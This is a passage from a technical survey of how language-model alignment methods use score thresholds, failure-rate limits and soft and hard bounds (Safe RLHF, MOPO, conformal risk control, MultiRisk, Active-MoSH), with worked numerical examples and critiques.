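| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | impossible |

A limit of −3 has no effect, and one of −5 is impossible to meet. The limits that make a difference all lie within a range of about one point, which someone who hasn't seen the table would find only by luck. Near the end of that range, tightening the limit by a quarter of a point multiplies the weight on harmfulness by ten. A developer could compute such a table from the calibration data and show users only the useful part of the scale.

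LARA's multiplier is exactly justified only when the system chooses between complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues call it a heuristic for methods that steer each token, because the right probability for a token depends on every way the response could continue. SITAlign has to approximate those continuations too. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, token-by-token methods were less helpful than the original model, as measured by the reward models. Choosing among complete responses worked best of the methods without retraining, though Safe RLHF, which builds the limit into training, did better still. Choosing among complete responses also lets the system check the actual score against a user's threshold before showing her anything.

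Other researchers have tried to control violations more directly. Carleton and colleagues mention a method by Ji and colleagues that predicts how likely an unfinished response is to break a constraint. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) deals with diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Its method adjusts the multipliers between rounds and, unlike SITAlign, has a bound on the expected violation. Enforcing the constraints more aggressively tightens the bound but takes the text further from what the original model would have written.

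Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-4 family, rate responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. When LARA chose among complete responses, these ratings were nearly the same with a multiplier of 0, 0.6 or 2, although separate reward models measured a clear drop in harmfulness between 0 and 0.6. Across all methods tested, GPT's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. They conclude that GPT tends to combine the two criteria into a general impression of quality, and they recommend using the reward models to check whether a system meets its limit.

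If GPT-4 does the same, SITAlign's threshold of −12 may partly mark the point at which responses become good overall. This is uncertain because Chehade and colleagues used a different model and asked it whether responses were harmless, which may keep the criteria further apart than asking for two ratings out of ten. It is also possible that GPT's ratings are right and the reward models separate the criteria too sharply, since people may well find a dangerous answer unhelpful. Neither group collected human ratings that could settle this.

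## Constrained training: thresholds chosen by developers

SITAlign and LARA apply thresholds while a language model generates text, so each request could in principle have its own threshold. Developers can also build a threshold into the model during training. The finished model needs no trial completions, but all its users get the same threshold.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

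### A cost limit with a meaningful zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a small open model, Alpaca-7B, to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. Annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe, then ranked responses to the same prompt for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. The paper used the safety labels and harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, a reward model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

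Training on the safe and unsafe labels pushes the cost of unsafe responses above 0 and the cost of safe ones below it, so 0 marks the border between them. The cost also translates roughly into a probability. If the cost model is well calibrated, a response at 0 has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and one at −3 has a chance of about 5%. SITAlign's harmlessness scores had no such reference point, so GPT-4 had to find the threshold of −12 afterwards.

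Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two. The average doesn't determine what share of responses is unsafe. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −3, but 10% of responses are unsafe because their cost is above 0.

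After the third round, the share of test responses that annotators judged harmful had fallen from 53% for the original model to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Some of the improvement in safety probably came from attack prompts that the researchers wrote and added from the second round on.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven different fixed weights on harmfulness, from 0.01 to 100, and report that none did as well as the limit. This is a better test than the single comparison between SITAlign and weighted decoding. The result is puzzling because training enforces the limit through a Lagrange multiplier, and if the multiplier converges, using its final value as a fixed weight should in theory give the same result. The right weight may have been between two of the seven, or it may help to change the weight as the model improves.

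*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for having no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Its own method replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with high probability.

### Thresholds from overoptimisation

Developers can also choose a threshold by starting from the flaws of the reward model, which only approximates what people want. When they train a language model against it, the scores it gives almost always go up, but according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the responses improve by people's standards only for a while and then often get worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this effect, called overoptimisation, as a central problem of RLHF.

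Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, so they could see when a smaller model's score diverged from the gold score. Their set-up does not capture the further gap between the labels people give and what they really want.

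In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues proposed using this point of divergence as a threshold. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method for a single reward model. Developers first train language models to get the highest reward they can and plot the gold score against the reward. They note the reward beyond which the gold score stops improving, repeat this several times and keep the most conservative value. Then they train the final model to reach that reward while staying as close as possible to the original model.

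This threshold marks where the score stops being reliable, which has little to do with when a user is satisfied. A humour score might be reliable up to 7, while a user who wants an occasional joke may be happy at 3. If a better reward model made the score reliable up to 9, the threshold would rise even though nobody wanted more jokes.

### MOPO: a threshold without reward scores

The methods above all need reward scores. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, train directly on pairs of responses, each with a label for every criterion that records which response is better. They observe that users seldom state explicit weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even imply. Their method, MOPO, solves this problem:

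maximise P(y beats y′ on the main criterion) − τ × (distance from a reference model)

subject to P(y beats y′ on criterion k) ≥ bₖ for every other criterion k

Here y is a response from the model being trained, y′ is a response to the same prompt from a fixed comparison model, and τ sets how strongly the method discourages the model being trained from drifting. The probabilities are averages over prompts and responses.

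A bound of 0.6 on harmlessness therefore means that the new model's response is the less harmful of the two at least 60% of the time. Most people could understand that, and it doesn't depend on the units of any score. But how hard the bound is to meet depends on the comparison model. Suppose the possible responses are the earlier full answer (A), partial answer (B) and refusal (C), a tie counts as half a win, and there is no penalty for drifting. If the comparison model always writes A, a new model can meet the bound by writing A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 is 0.6. If the comparison model always refuses, no model can meet the bound, because even another refusal only ties, which scores 0.5. With win rates, a slightly less harmful response also counts as much as a far less harmful one.

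To solve the problem, MOPO gives each response in the data an importance of

exp[(p + λq) / τ − 1]

where p is the response's win rate on the main criterion, q is its win rate on the other, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the bound. The language model learns to imitate the responses in proportion to their importance. As in Safe RLHF, the final λ is a weight that a developer could have set from the start, so the bound mainly saves the work of finding it.

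A limited set of comparisons can make a model look safer than it is. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore compare the bound with a pessimistic estimate, the lowest win rate that a slight reweighting of the data could produce. A setting ε controls how much reweighting to allow. If 60% of the labels favour the model's responses, an ε of 0.02 lowers the estimate to about 50%. (In the formula published for practical use, a minus sign is missing. Taken literally, it gives the highest win rate instead of the lowest, but this is probably a misprint.)

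### A bound that follows the model

Someone still has to choose the bound bₖ. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that a high enough bound leads to a Pareto-optimal model, but they consider the condition too conservative, and checking it requires re-evaluating every candidate model at every step. Because they write that the exact thresholds are unknown in practice, MOPO resets the bound at regular intervals to a recent model version's win rate multiplied by a factor β between 0 and 1.

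With β at 0.9 and a win rate of 0.6, the bound is 0.54. If the model then drops to 0.54, the next bound is 0.486, and after five such drops it is about 0.32. A bound set this way limits how fast harmlessness can fall, but not how far. This decline may never happen, since training can improve both criteria together, and Agnihotri and colleagues report stable results for different values of β. But it is a strange way to treat a safety limit. Simon's house seller also lowers his minimum when offers disappoint, but he bears the consequences himself.

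The smallest model in the experiments was phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with several methods, including Rewards-in-Context, which takes target scores in the prompt, and PARM, which steers a model with the user's weights. They chose the best-scoring user inputs for these two. Separate reward models then scored the responses. In each pair below, the first score is for the criterion that MOPO maximised and the second for the one it kept above a bound:

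| Task | Rewards-in-Context | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| Humorous, harmless | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.36 |
| No invented facts, faithful | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.39 |
| Preferred summary, faithful | 0.39, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |

MOPO beat Rewards-in-Context on every score. It scored higher than PARM on both criteria in the two assistant tasks, but lower on faithfulness in the two summary tasks. None of the gaps between MOPO and PARM exceeds 0.04, and scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08, so with only five runs, chance could explain the gaps. These results suggest that MOPO did about as well as PARM, a good weighted method, without requiring anyone to choose weights.

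MOPO's results were more mixed in a test with three criteria on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β. It scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

Agnihotri and colleagues also trained models to keep response length within a range. Length is easy to set a threshold on because measuring it requires no reward model and users know what it means. The average length fell within the range each time, but individual responses could still fall outside it, and a user who asks for at most 100 words wants every answer to be that short.

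### Weights for some criteria, thresholds for others

Some criteria suit weights better than thresholds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses both. Its method maximises a weighted sum of some criteria while keeping the average score on each of the others above a threshold. For example, helpfulness could have a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, with a minimum average score for harmlessness. The weights are supposed to express the user's own trade-offs, but the method needs them before training starts, so in practice a developer would have to choose them or train a model for each set of weights.

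Methods like Safe RLHF adjust the model and the multipliers in turn, which can make training oscillate. The multiplier rises while the model is too harmful, the model becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and the model becomes harmful again. Theory often guarantees only that the average over all these versions is close to the best solution, but developers release only the last version.

Li, Ju and Shroff dampen the swings by predicting the next step. In their experiment, the multiplier responds to twice the current shortfall minus the previous one. If the shortfall was 0.3 and is now 0.1, the result is −0.1, so the multiplier starts to fall before the model reaches the threshold.

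They prove that with this correction the last version approaches the best solution, and that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some model can meet every threshold with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. It also assumes that training can set the probability of each response freely. Training a real network doesn't allow this, so for that case they prove only that the last version ends up near the best solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

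The result does not show that the threshold is sensible or that individual responses meet it. In the paper's toy example, a model chooses between a useful response that misses the safety threshold by 0.7 points and a useless one that exceeds it by 0.3. The method converges to the best solution, which gives the unsafe response 30% of the time.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The test had one criterion to maximise and one threshold, so it involved no trade-off between weights. They deliberately used large training steps to make the standard method unstable, setting the step size for the multiplier to 0.5, while Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04. The new method scored better than the standard one on both helpfulness and safety, which shows that it tolerates poor settings but not that it improves on a well-tuned run of the standard method.

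### Who should set the threshold

In constrained training, the user answers no questions about weights or thresholds, because other people do that work. For Safe RLHF, a contractor started with about 200 candidate annotators and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers also checked a sample of every batch and required 90% agreement. They therefore largely decided where the border between safe and unsafe lay, and they also chose how far below it the average had to stay.

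Developers should set the thresholds for serious harm, because someone who wants instructions for hurting others would set a low one, and the victims have no say in his settings. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, mentions safety requirements for language models alongside safety-critical rules for self-driving cars, which nobody expects passengers to adjust. A fixed limit also holds when the user is tempted to exceed it, unlike the price limits that the gorilla tourists broke. Developers can test one model thoroughly before release, and they have the resources to collect the hundred or more judgements needed to calibrate a threshold.

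The argument is much weaker for other kinds of content. Dai and colleagues' annotators called a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include child abuse and terrorism but also adult content and controversial political topics. A novelist and a school could reasonably want different limits on adult content, but the cost model puts everything on one scale with one limit. Even after training, annotators agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time, so many users would presumably disagree with the limit too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, raises the same worry about RLHF in general, which optimises for the intentions of paid annotators when users may want something else.

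A shared average can also be unfair between users. In the earlier example with two prompts, the optimiser met the threshold by refusing 80% of the time on one prompt and never on the other. If different people ask the two prompts, one group gets the refusals and the other gets the unsafe answers. Raising the threshold would not fix this by itself, because the optimiser would still add refusals wherever they reduce helpfulness the least.

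A bad setting for humour or brevity inconveniences only the person who chose it, so developers have little reason to fix one level for everybody. Even for harmlessness, a developer could train in a minimum and let a system that checks complete responses apply a stricter threshold for users who want one. A parent could tighten the limit on a family account, but nobody could set it below the developer's minimum.

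## MultiRisk: from a tolerated failure rate to a score threshold

A parent who wants a stricter limit on a family account could state it as a failure rate, such as "at most 5 unsafe answers in 100". Statisticians can turn this rate into a score threshold using responses that people have already judged. The simplest method, conformal risk control, handles one limit. MultiRisk builds on it to handle several. However, its limits apply to refusals and other interventions, not to unsafe answers.

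### One limit, worked through

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Suppose a chat assistant writes one response to each prompt, shows it if its harmlessness score reaches the threshold, and refuses otherwise. The developer collects 199 prompts, and people judge whether the assistant's response to each is safe. The loss is 1 if an unsafe response gets through the filter and 0 otherwise. For n examples, a largest possible loss of B and a limit of α, the method picks the most permissive threshold at which

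(total loss on the judged examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is 1. With a limit of 5%, at most 9 unsafe responses may get through, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%.

The extra 1 stands for the next prompt. Nobody has judged its response, so the method counts it as unsafe and getting through. If at most 10 of all 200 responses are unsafe and get through, and the new prompt is no different in kind from the others, the chance that its response is one of them is at most 5%.

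The number of judged examples determines which limits are possible. The table shows how many unsafe responses may get through:

| Limit | 99 examples | 199 examples | 999 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 5% | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1% | refuse everything | refuse everything | 0 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels a program misses. They calibrated it on 1,000 images in each of 1,000 random splits of the data. The program missed 9.87% on average, so the method was not needlessly strict.

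The proof needs two main assumptions. The first, exchangeability, is that new prompts resemble the judged ones closely enough that any order of the 200 is equally likely. The second is that the loss never rises when the threshold gets stricter. This holds for a filter that either shows a response or refuses, but it can fail for the threshold rule that picks the most helpful of several candidates. A stricter threshold might exclude a safe response that scored 4.5 and leave an unsafe one that the reward model wrongly scored at 6. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this second assumption the failure rate can exceed the limit by almost any amount. They address this by counting, for each example, the worst loss at the current threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires only that the chosen threshold depend little on any single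 example.

### What the 5% promises

"At most 5 unsafe answers in 100" could refer to 100 prompts or to 100 answers that the user sees. The calculation above uses prompts. If the filter refuses 99 of the 199 prompts and 9 unsafe responses get through, 9% of the answers the user sees are unsafe. A user who states a limit probably means the answers she sees, so a developer should either control that rate or tell her which rate the setting uses.

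*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the 5% is also an average over possible sets of judged examples. Suppose many developers each judge 199 responses from the same assistant and choose a threshold by this rule. If unsafe responses are common enough for the limit to matter and no two scores are equal, about 46% of the developers will have a true failure rate above 5% and about one in ten will have a rate above 7%, but users will not know whether their developer is among them.

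*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method with a firmer guarantee. The user chooses a limit and an error level δ, and the true failure rate stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The method tests each candidate threshold by calculating how likely results at least as good would be if the true failure rate were at the limit. With 199 examples and a limit of 5%, a threshold with a true failure rate of 5% would let through 5 or fewer unsafe responses about 6% of the time, and 6 or fewer about 13% of the time. If δ is 10%, a threshold therefore passes with 5 unsafe responses but not with 6.

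Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. If 100 thresholds all break the limit and the tests are independent, at least one will almost certainly pass at a δ of 10%, by the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, but with 100 thresholds it allows only 1 unsafe response. It is better to test the strictest threshold first, then loosen it step by step and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, so 5 unsafe responses are still allowed.

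Learn then Test does not require the loss to fall as the threshold tightens, so it can control the share of unsafe answers among those the user sees, or test a system that chooses between several candidate responses. But with such a system, people may have to judge new responses for each threshold, because the system may choose different candidates.

### How MultiRisk sets several thresholds

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a series of filters. Each has a score for some fault, such as harmfulness or uncertainty, and a response passes if its score is no higher than the threshold. The first filter that a response fails determines what happens. The system might refuse, add a warning that it is unsure, or write another response. Each intervention has a cost to the company that runs the system. A refusal, for example, may drive the user away. A limit in MultiRisk caps the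 average cost of one filter's interventions.

If every refusal counts as 1, a limit of 5% lets the filter refuse at most 5 requests in 100. MultiRisk then makes the filter about as strict as the limit allows. A limit on refusals is easy to understand, but users can learn little about safety from it. If 20% of all responses are unsafe and the score identifies them perfectly, a filter that refuses 5% still lets the other 15% through.

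Suppose a developer has 199 calibration responses and a system that filters first for violence and then for privacy, with a limit of 5% and a cost of 1 per refusal for each filter. MultiRisk first finds the strictest violence threshold that refuses at most 9 of the responses. It then sets the privacy threshold so that this filter refuses at most 9 of the remaining responses.

The order matters because a response that fails both filters counts only against the violence limit. A looser violence threshold sends more responses to the privacy filter, which may then have to be loosened too. Adding a third filter at the end leaves the first two thresholds unchanged. The limits add up, so if both are 5%, the system may refuse up to 10% of requests.

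When costs vary between responses, MultiRisk needs an extra correction. The violence threshold depends on the calibration responses but not on the new one, so the argument about 200 interchangeable prompts no longer works for the privacy filter. If costs run from 0 to 1, MultiRisk recalculates the violence threshold with a limit of 4.5% and uses this slightly looser version only to set the privacy threshold. This allows for more responses reaching the privacy filter than actually will.

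Joshi and colleagues prove that the average cost of each filter then stays within its limit if the responses are exchangeable and the developer knows the lowest and highest possible costs. They also prove that, under further conditions, the cost comes close to the limit, but this second guarantee weakens with each filter. In their example with three filters, costs between 0.5 and 1, and 199 responses, the cost can fall below the limit by up to 0.75 percentage points for the first filter, 2.75 for the second and 8.75 for the third. If the third filter's limit is 5%, the second guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that its cost comes anywhere near the limit.

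With too few calibration responses, MultiRisk sets the loosest threshold, so the filter blocks nothing. This happens with fewer than 19 responses if each refusal counts as 1 and the limit is 5%. In the same situation, conformal risk control with a limit on unsafe answers refuses everything. A developer who uses MultiRisk for safety should check that each filter is still active.

One of the paper's simulations shows this effect. It used 20 calibration examples and a filter whose interventions usually had a cost of at most 1, but a cost of 90 in 1% of cases. The limit on the average cost was 0.23. MultiRisk-Base, a version of the algorithm without the corrections, had an average cost of 0.67, largely because most sets of 20 examples contain no high-cost case. MultiRisk had a cost of 0 because it never intervened.

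### The experiment with a language model

Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk on responses from a version of Alpaca-7B to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe content, supplied two harm scores, one for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and one for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, which is high when the language model assigns low probability to its own wording. MultiRisk replaced any response that failed a filter with "Sorry, I can't answer that."

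The penalty for each refusal depended on how unhelpful it was for that prompt, as scored by the helpfulness model from Safe RLHF. Each limit started at 10% of the highest penalty in the calibration data. The researchers then raised one limit at a time to as much as 50% and averaged the results over ten random splits. MultiRisk kept all three penalties close to their limits, and so did MultiRisk-Base, because the corrections are small with 500 examples.

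Both versions were designed to minimise the total unhelpfulness of the responses that got through, and both also did better than Learn then Test on this measure. But a refused response adds nothing to the total, so refusing more responses never raises it. The lower total therefore doesn't show that users got more helpful answers, and the experiment did not measure how many unsafe answers they saw.

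The comparison also put Learn then Test at a disadvantage. That method limits the risk with high probability instead of on average, so Joshi and colleagues had to convert its limits, and they assumed the highest possible cost whenever its guarantee failed. With a δ of 5%, for example, a limit of 10% of the highest cost shrinks to about 5.3%. They also used the Bonferroni correction, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had found that testing thresholds in a fixed order worked much better.

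### Limits on several kinds of harm

A user who wants at most 1% of responses to be violent and at most 5% to violate privacy does not need MultiRisk. A developer can apply conformal risk control to each criterion separately and show only responses that pass both filters. Adding the privacy filter can only reduce the number of violent responses shown, and vice versa, so both limits hold. This may be stricter than necessary because each filter also removes some responses that violate the other criterion.

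Learn then Test can instead test combinations of thresholds and accept one only if it passes on every criterion. However, 100 levels on each of three criteria give a million combinations. With the Bonferroni correction and 199 examples, no combination could pass at a 5% limit and a δ of 10%, even if no unsafe response got through. The developer would need more examples or a good order for testing the combinations.

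Separate limits are useful because an overall rate can hide the failures that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) makes this point about AI agents that send emails or run commands. Text from an untrusted source may be acceptable in the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. The paper therefore sets a separate threshold and limit for each role that text can play. Similarly, if medical questions are a tenth of a chat assistant's prompts, the assistant could fail on half of them and still meet a 5% overall limit, as long as it never fails on other prompts.

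A strict limit on failures can make an assistant less useful. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that removing doubtful claims to meet an error limit often leaves responses incomplete or unhelpful. A user choosing between a 5% and a 1% failure rate should therefore also see how many requests the assistant would refuse at each setting. If she limits both unsafe answers and refusals, there may be no threshold that meets both limits.

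### What people still have to do

Joshi and colleagues assume that the company has already chosen the limits. In a question-answering test of conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed an average error of 0.3, on a scale based on how many words an answer shares with a correct one. They chose this limit because it typically gave nearly correct answers. Ordinary users could choose limits in the same way, by looking at examples of what each one lets through.

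Examples would help because small percentages are easy to misread. A user may take 1% to mean "almost never", but if she gets 20 answers a day, a 1% rate means about one unsafe answer every five days. Over 100 answers, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 63% at a 1% rate and about 10% at 0.1%. The only probability judgements on Larichev's list of judgements that people make reliably are qualitative, so a number such as 0.3% may be as hard to choose as a weight. An assistant could instead offer "about once a week" or "about once a year" and calculate the percentage from how often she uses it. Her choice would also depend on the harm, since one dangerous instruction a week is much worse than one insult a week.

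People also have to judge the calibration responses, unless an AI judge does it, as in SITAlign. They can save work by judging the responses with the safest scores first. With 199 responses and a 5% limit, they can stop at the tenth unsafe one, because the threshold must lie just above its score. Once they have judged all 199, the same set can serve users with different limits. Someone who wants 3% gets the threshold at which at most 5 unsafe responses get through, without any new judging. But the guarantee covers only what the judges call unsafe. If they miss a third of the unsafe responses at random, a rate of 5% by their judgments is really 7.5%.

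### When the model or the prompts change

Suppose 10% of prompts are on risky subjects and lead to an unsafe answer 32% of the time, while the rest do so 2% of the time. The overall rate of unsafe answers is 5%. If a news story or a wave of attacks raises the share of risky prompts to 30%, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

A developer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it with a weighted version of conformal risk control, in which each risky example would count three times as much as before and each ordinary one slightly less. This works only if the assistant still responds to each kind of prompt in the same way, so the weighting can't correct for a new model. An updated model might write dangerous answers in a careful tone that the reward model scores favorably, and more of them would pass the old threshold. A new reward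 model can also make the old threshold wrong.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound for arbitrary changes, but it adds up the differences between the new case and every calibration example. With 199 examples and a difference of 0.01 each, the bound on the failure rate is above 100%. If the examples all come from one source and are independent of the new case, a simpler argument gives a bound of 6%, which is the original 5% limit plus the difference of 0.01. Even then, the developer has to know the size of the difference, which is hard to estimate before anyone has judged responses to the new prompts.

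The safest remedy is to recalibrate. Rahman and colleagues offer their guarantees only if the data are exchangeable or after recalibration. They report, however, that their method also kept to its limits more consistently than its rivals when the model or the attacks changed. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which checks claims as a language model writes them and finds settings that meet a target risk, also relies on exchangeability. For each recalibration, the developer needs newly judged responses to find the score that now corresponds to the user's limit. The user can keep that limit at 5% without answering any questions again.

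## Active-MoSH: adjusting soft and hard thresholds by hand

A user can understand a failure rate such as 5% before she has seen any responses, but she has to try a harmlessness score of 4 to find out what it gets her. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a system designed for this kind of trial and error. Each criterion has two thresholds, a soft one for the level she wants and a hard one for the level she insists on. The system shows her a few options, she moves one threshold, and the system searches again.

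An earlier system from the same Stanford group, MoSH, takes both thresholds once, at the start. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, describe it. (MoSH came first, although its paper has the later date.)

### Targets and limits in radiotherapy

The main example in both papers is brachytherapy for cervical cancer, in which doctors place a radioactive source inside the body near the tumour. A treatment plan must give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. Clinicians often plan while the patient is under anaesthesia, and planning by hand usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. Computing enough plans to map all the trade-offs could take hours.

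The clinician who worked with the group already thinks in soft and hard thresholds. Doses are in centigrays (cGy), a unit of absorbed radiation:

| Criterion | Soft threshold | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour coverage | at least 95% | at least 90% |
| Bladder dose | at most 513 cGy | at most 601 cGy |
| Rectum dose | at most 352 cGy | at most 464 cGy |
| Bowel dose | at most 411 cGy | at most 464 cGy |

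She normally uses these numbers, so nobody had to elicit them. The MoSH paper cites professional guidelines for targets and limits of this kind. The numbers also have a medical meaning, because too much radiation to the bladder causes complications that doctors can recognise.

In Active-MoSH, users show which of their limits are firm by choosing whether to set the soft or the hard threshold. The gorilla tourists had no way to do this.

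### The soft-hard utility function

Both systems convert a plan's level on each criterion into a utility, a number saying how satisfactory that level is. For a criterion on which more is better, let x be the level, H the hard threshold and S the soft one. The published formula then simplifies to

u(x) = −∞ if x < H

u(x) = (x − H) / (S − H) if H ≤ x ≤ S

u(x) = 1 + β(x − S) / (S − H) if S < x < T

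u(x) = 1 + β(T − S) / (S − H) if x ≥ T

A level at the hard threshold has a utility of 0, and one at the soft threshold has a utility of 1. Beyond the soft threshold, further improvement counts for only a fraction β of what it did before, and beyond the saturation point T it counts for nothing. Active-MoSH sets β to 0.25 and T to H + 3.9(S − H). For doses, where less is better, the same formula runs in the other direction:

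| Tumour coverage | Bladder dose | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| below 90% | above 601 cGy | −∞ |
| 90% | 601 cGy | 0 |
| 92.5% | 557 cGy | 0.5 |
| 95% | 513 cGy | 1 |
| 97.5% | 469 cGy | 1.125 |
| 100% | 425 cGy | 1.25 |
| impossible | 258 cGy or less | 1.725 |

This resembles Swait's penalty model with a hard limit added below the target. Each point of coverage is worth four times as much below the target as above it, as in Swait's formula when the penalty is three times the weight.

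The two thresholds also make utilities independent of the units of measurement. If a hospital recorded doses in grays instead of centigrays, the thresholds would change along with the doses and every utility would stay the same. Utilities also range from just acceptable to fully satisfactory, so a weight on a criterion has a definite meaning.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the saturation point. MoSH used a multiplier of 2, which would put the saturation points at 100% coverage and 425 cGy. Chen and colleagues raised it to 3.9 because they found the higher value made the search more robust in interactive use. But coverage cannot exceed 100%, so its utility cannot exceed 1.25, while the utility of a very low bladder dose can now reach 1.725. This affects how the system ranks plans, even though no clinician asked for the change.

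### Combining the criteria

The system still needs weights to combine the utilities. It multiplies each criterion's shortfall from an ideal level by that criterion's weight, and scores a plan mainly by the largest result rather than by adding up the utilities. The score is the negative of that largest weighted shortfall, with a small extra deduction for the total shortfall.

This rule can select B, the partial answer from the earlier example, which no weighted sum ranks first. If we use the raw scores with an ideal of (10, 10) and ignore the small deduction, equal weights give the full answer A (10, 0) and the refusal C (0, 10) a largest weighted shortfall of 5 each, and B (4, 5) one of 3. B wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 1/3 and 5/8.

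Chen and colleagues report that the trade-off between tumour coverage and bladder dose in their clinical case is non-convex, so a weighted sum would miss some of the best plans. This is at least one example that bears on the earlier question of how often real problems have such dents.

The user never states the weights. MoSH deals with this by choosing a small set of plans that contains a good one for any plausible weights. It first computes a larger set in the region that the thresholds mark out, using a statistical model to predict which plans are worth computing. It then picks the few for which

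(score of the best plan shown) / (score of the best plan available)

is as high as possible under the least favourable weights.

Suppose there are three plans, and their scores depend on what the clinician cares about:

| Plan | Mostly tumour | Both equally | Mostly bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| R | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The best single plan to show is Q, which gives every clinician at least 70% of the best score available to her. The best pair is P and R, which guarantees 75%. A program that added one plan at a time would start with Q, and adding either P or R next would not raise the guarantee above 70%. MoSH uses an algorithm that avoids this problem but sometimes shows more plans than requested.

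In the MoSH experiments, five plans captured over 99% of the utility of the larger set. This helps users because they have fewer plans to review, although the utility was calculated from simulated weights and the system's own formula.

### One round with a clinician

Active-MoSH also tries to learn the weights. It treats each threshold and weight as uncertain and describes it with a probability distribution, which it narrows as the user responds.

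In one round, the clinician might start with a target of at least 95% coverage and see a handful of Pareto-optimal plans. Those with 95% coverage all have bladder doses close to 601 cGy. She decides this is too risky and lowers her coverage target to 93%. The system then updates its distributions and shows new plans. She can move only one threshold per round, because Chen and colleagues expect the relationships between several criteria to overwhelm people.

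The system doesn't take 93% at face value. It treats the number as a noisy reading of her true target, since few people can place a slider exactly where they want it. If the old estimate is m with a standard deviation of s, and the new reading is y with a standard deviation of n, the new estimate is

(m/s² + y/n²) / (1/s² + 1/n²)

Suppose the old estimate is 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the new reading is 93% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives a new estimate of (0.25 × 95 + 1 × 93) / 1.25, or 93.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the clinician leaves every threshold unchanged, the system treats this as confirmation of its estimates and narrows its distributions without moving them.

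The same move also provides evidence about the weights. The system ranks the plans on the screen by how close they are to the threshold she has just moved, and treats this ranking as if she had stated it. For each possible set of weights, it calculates how likely the ranking would be. With three plans whose scores in ranked order are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability is

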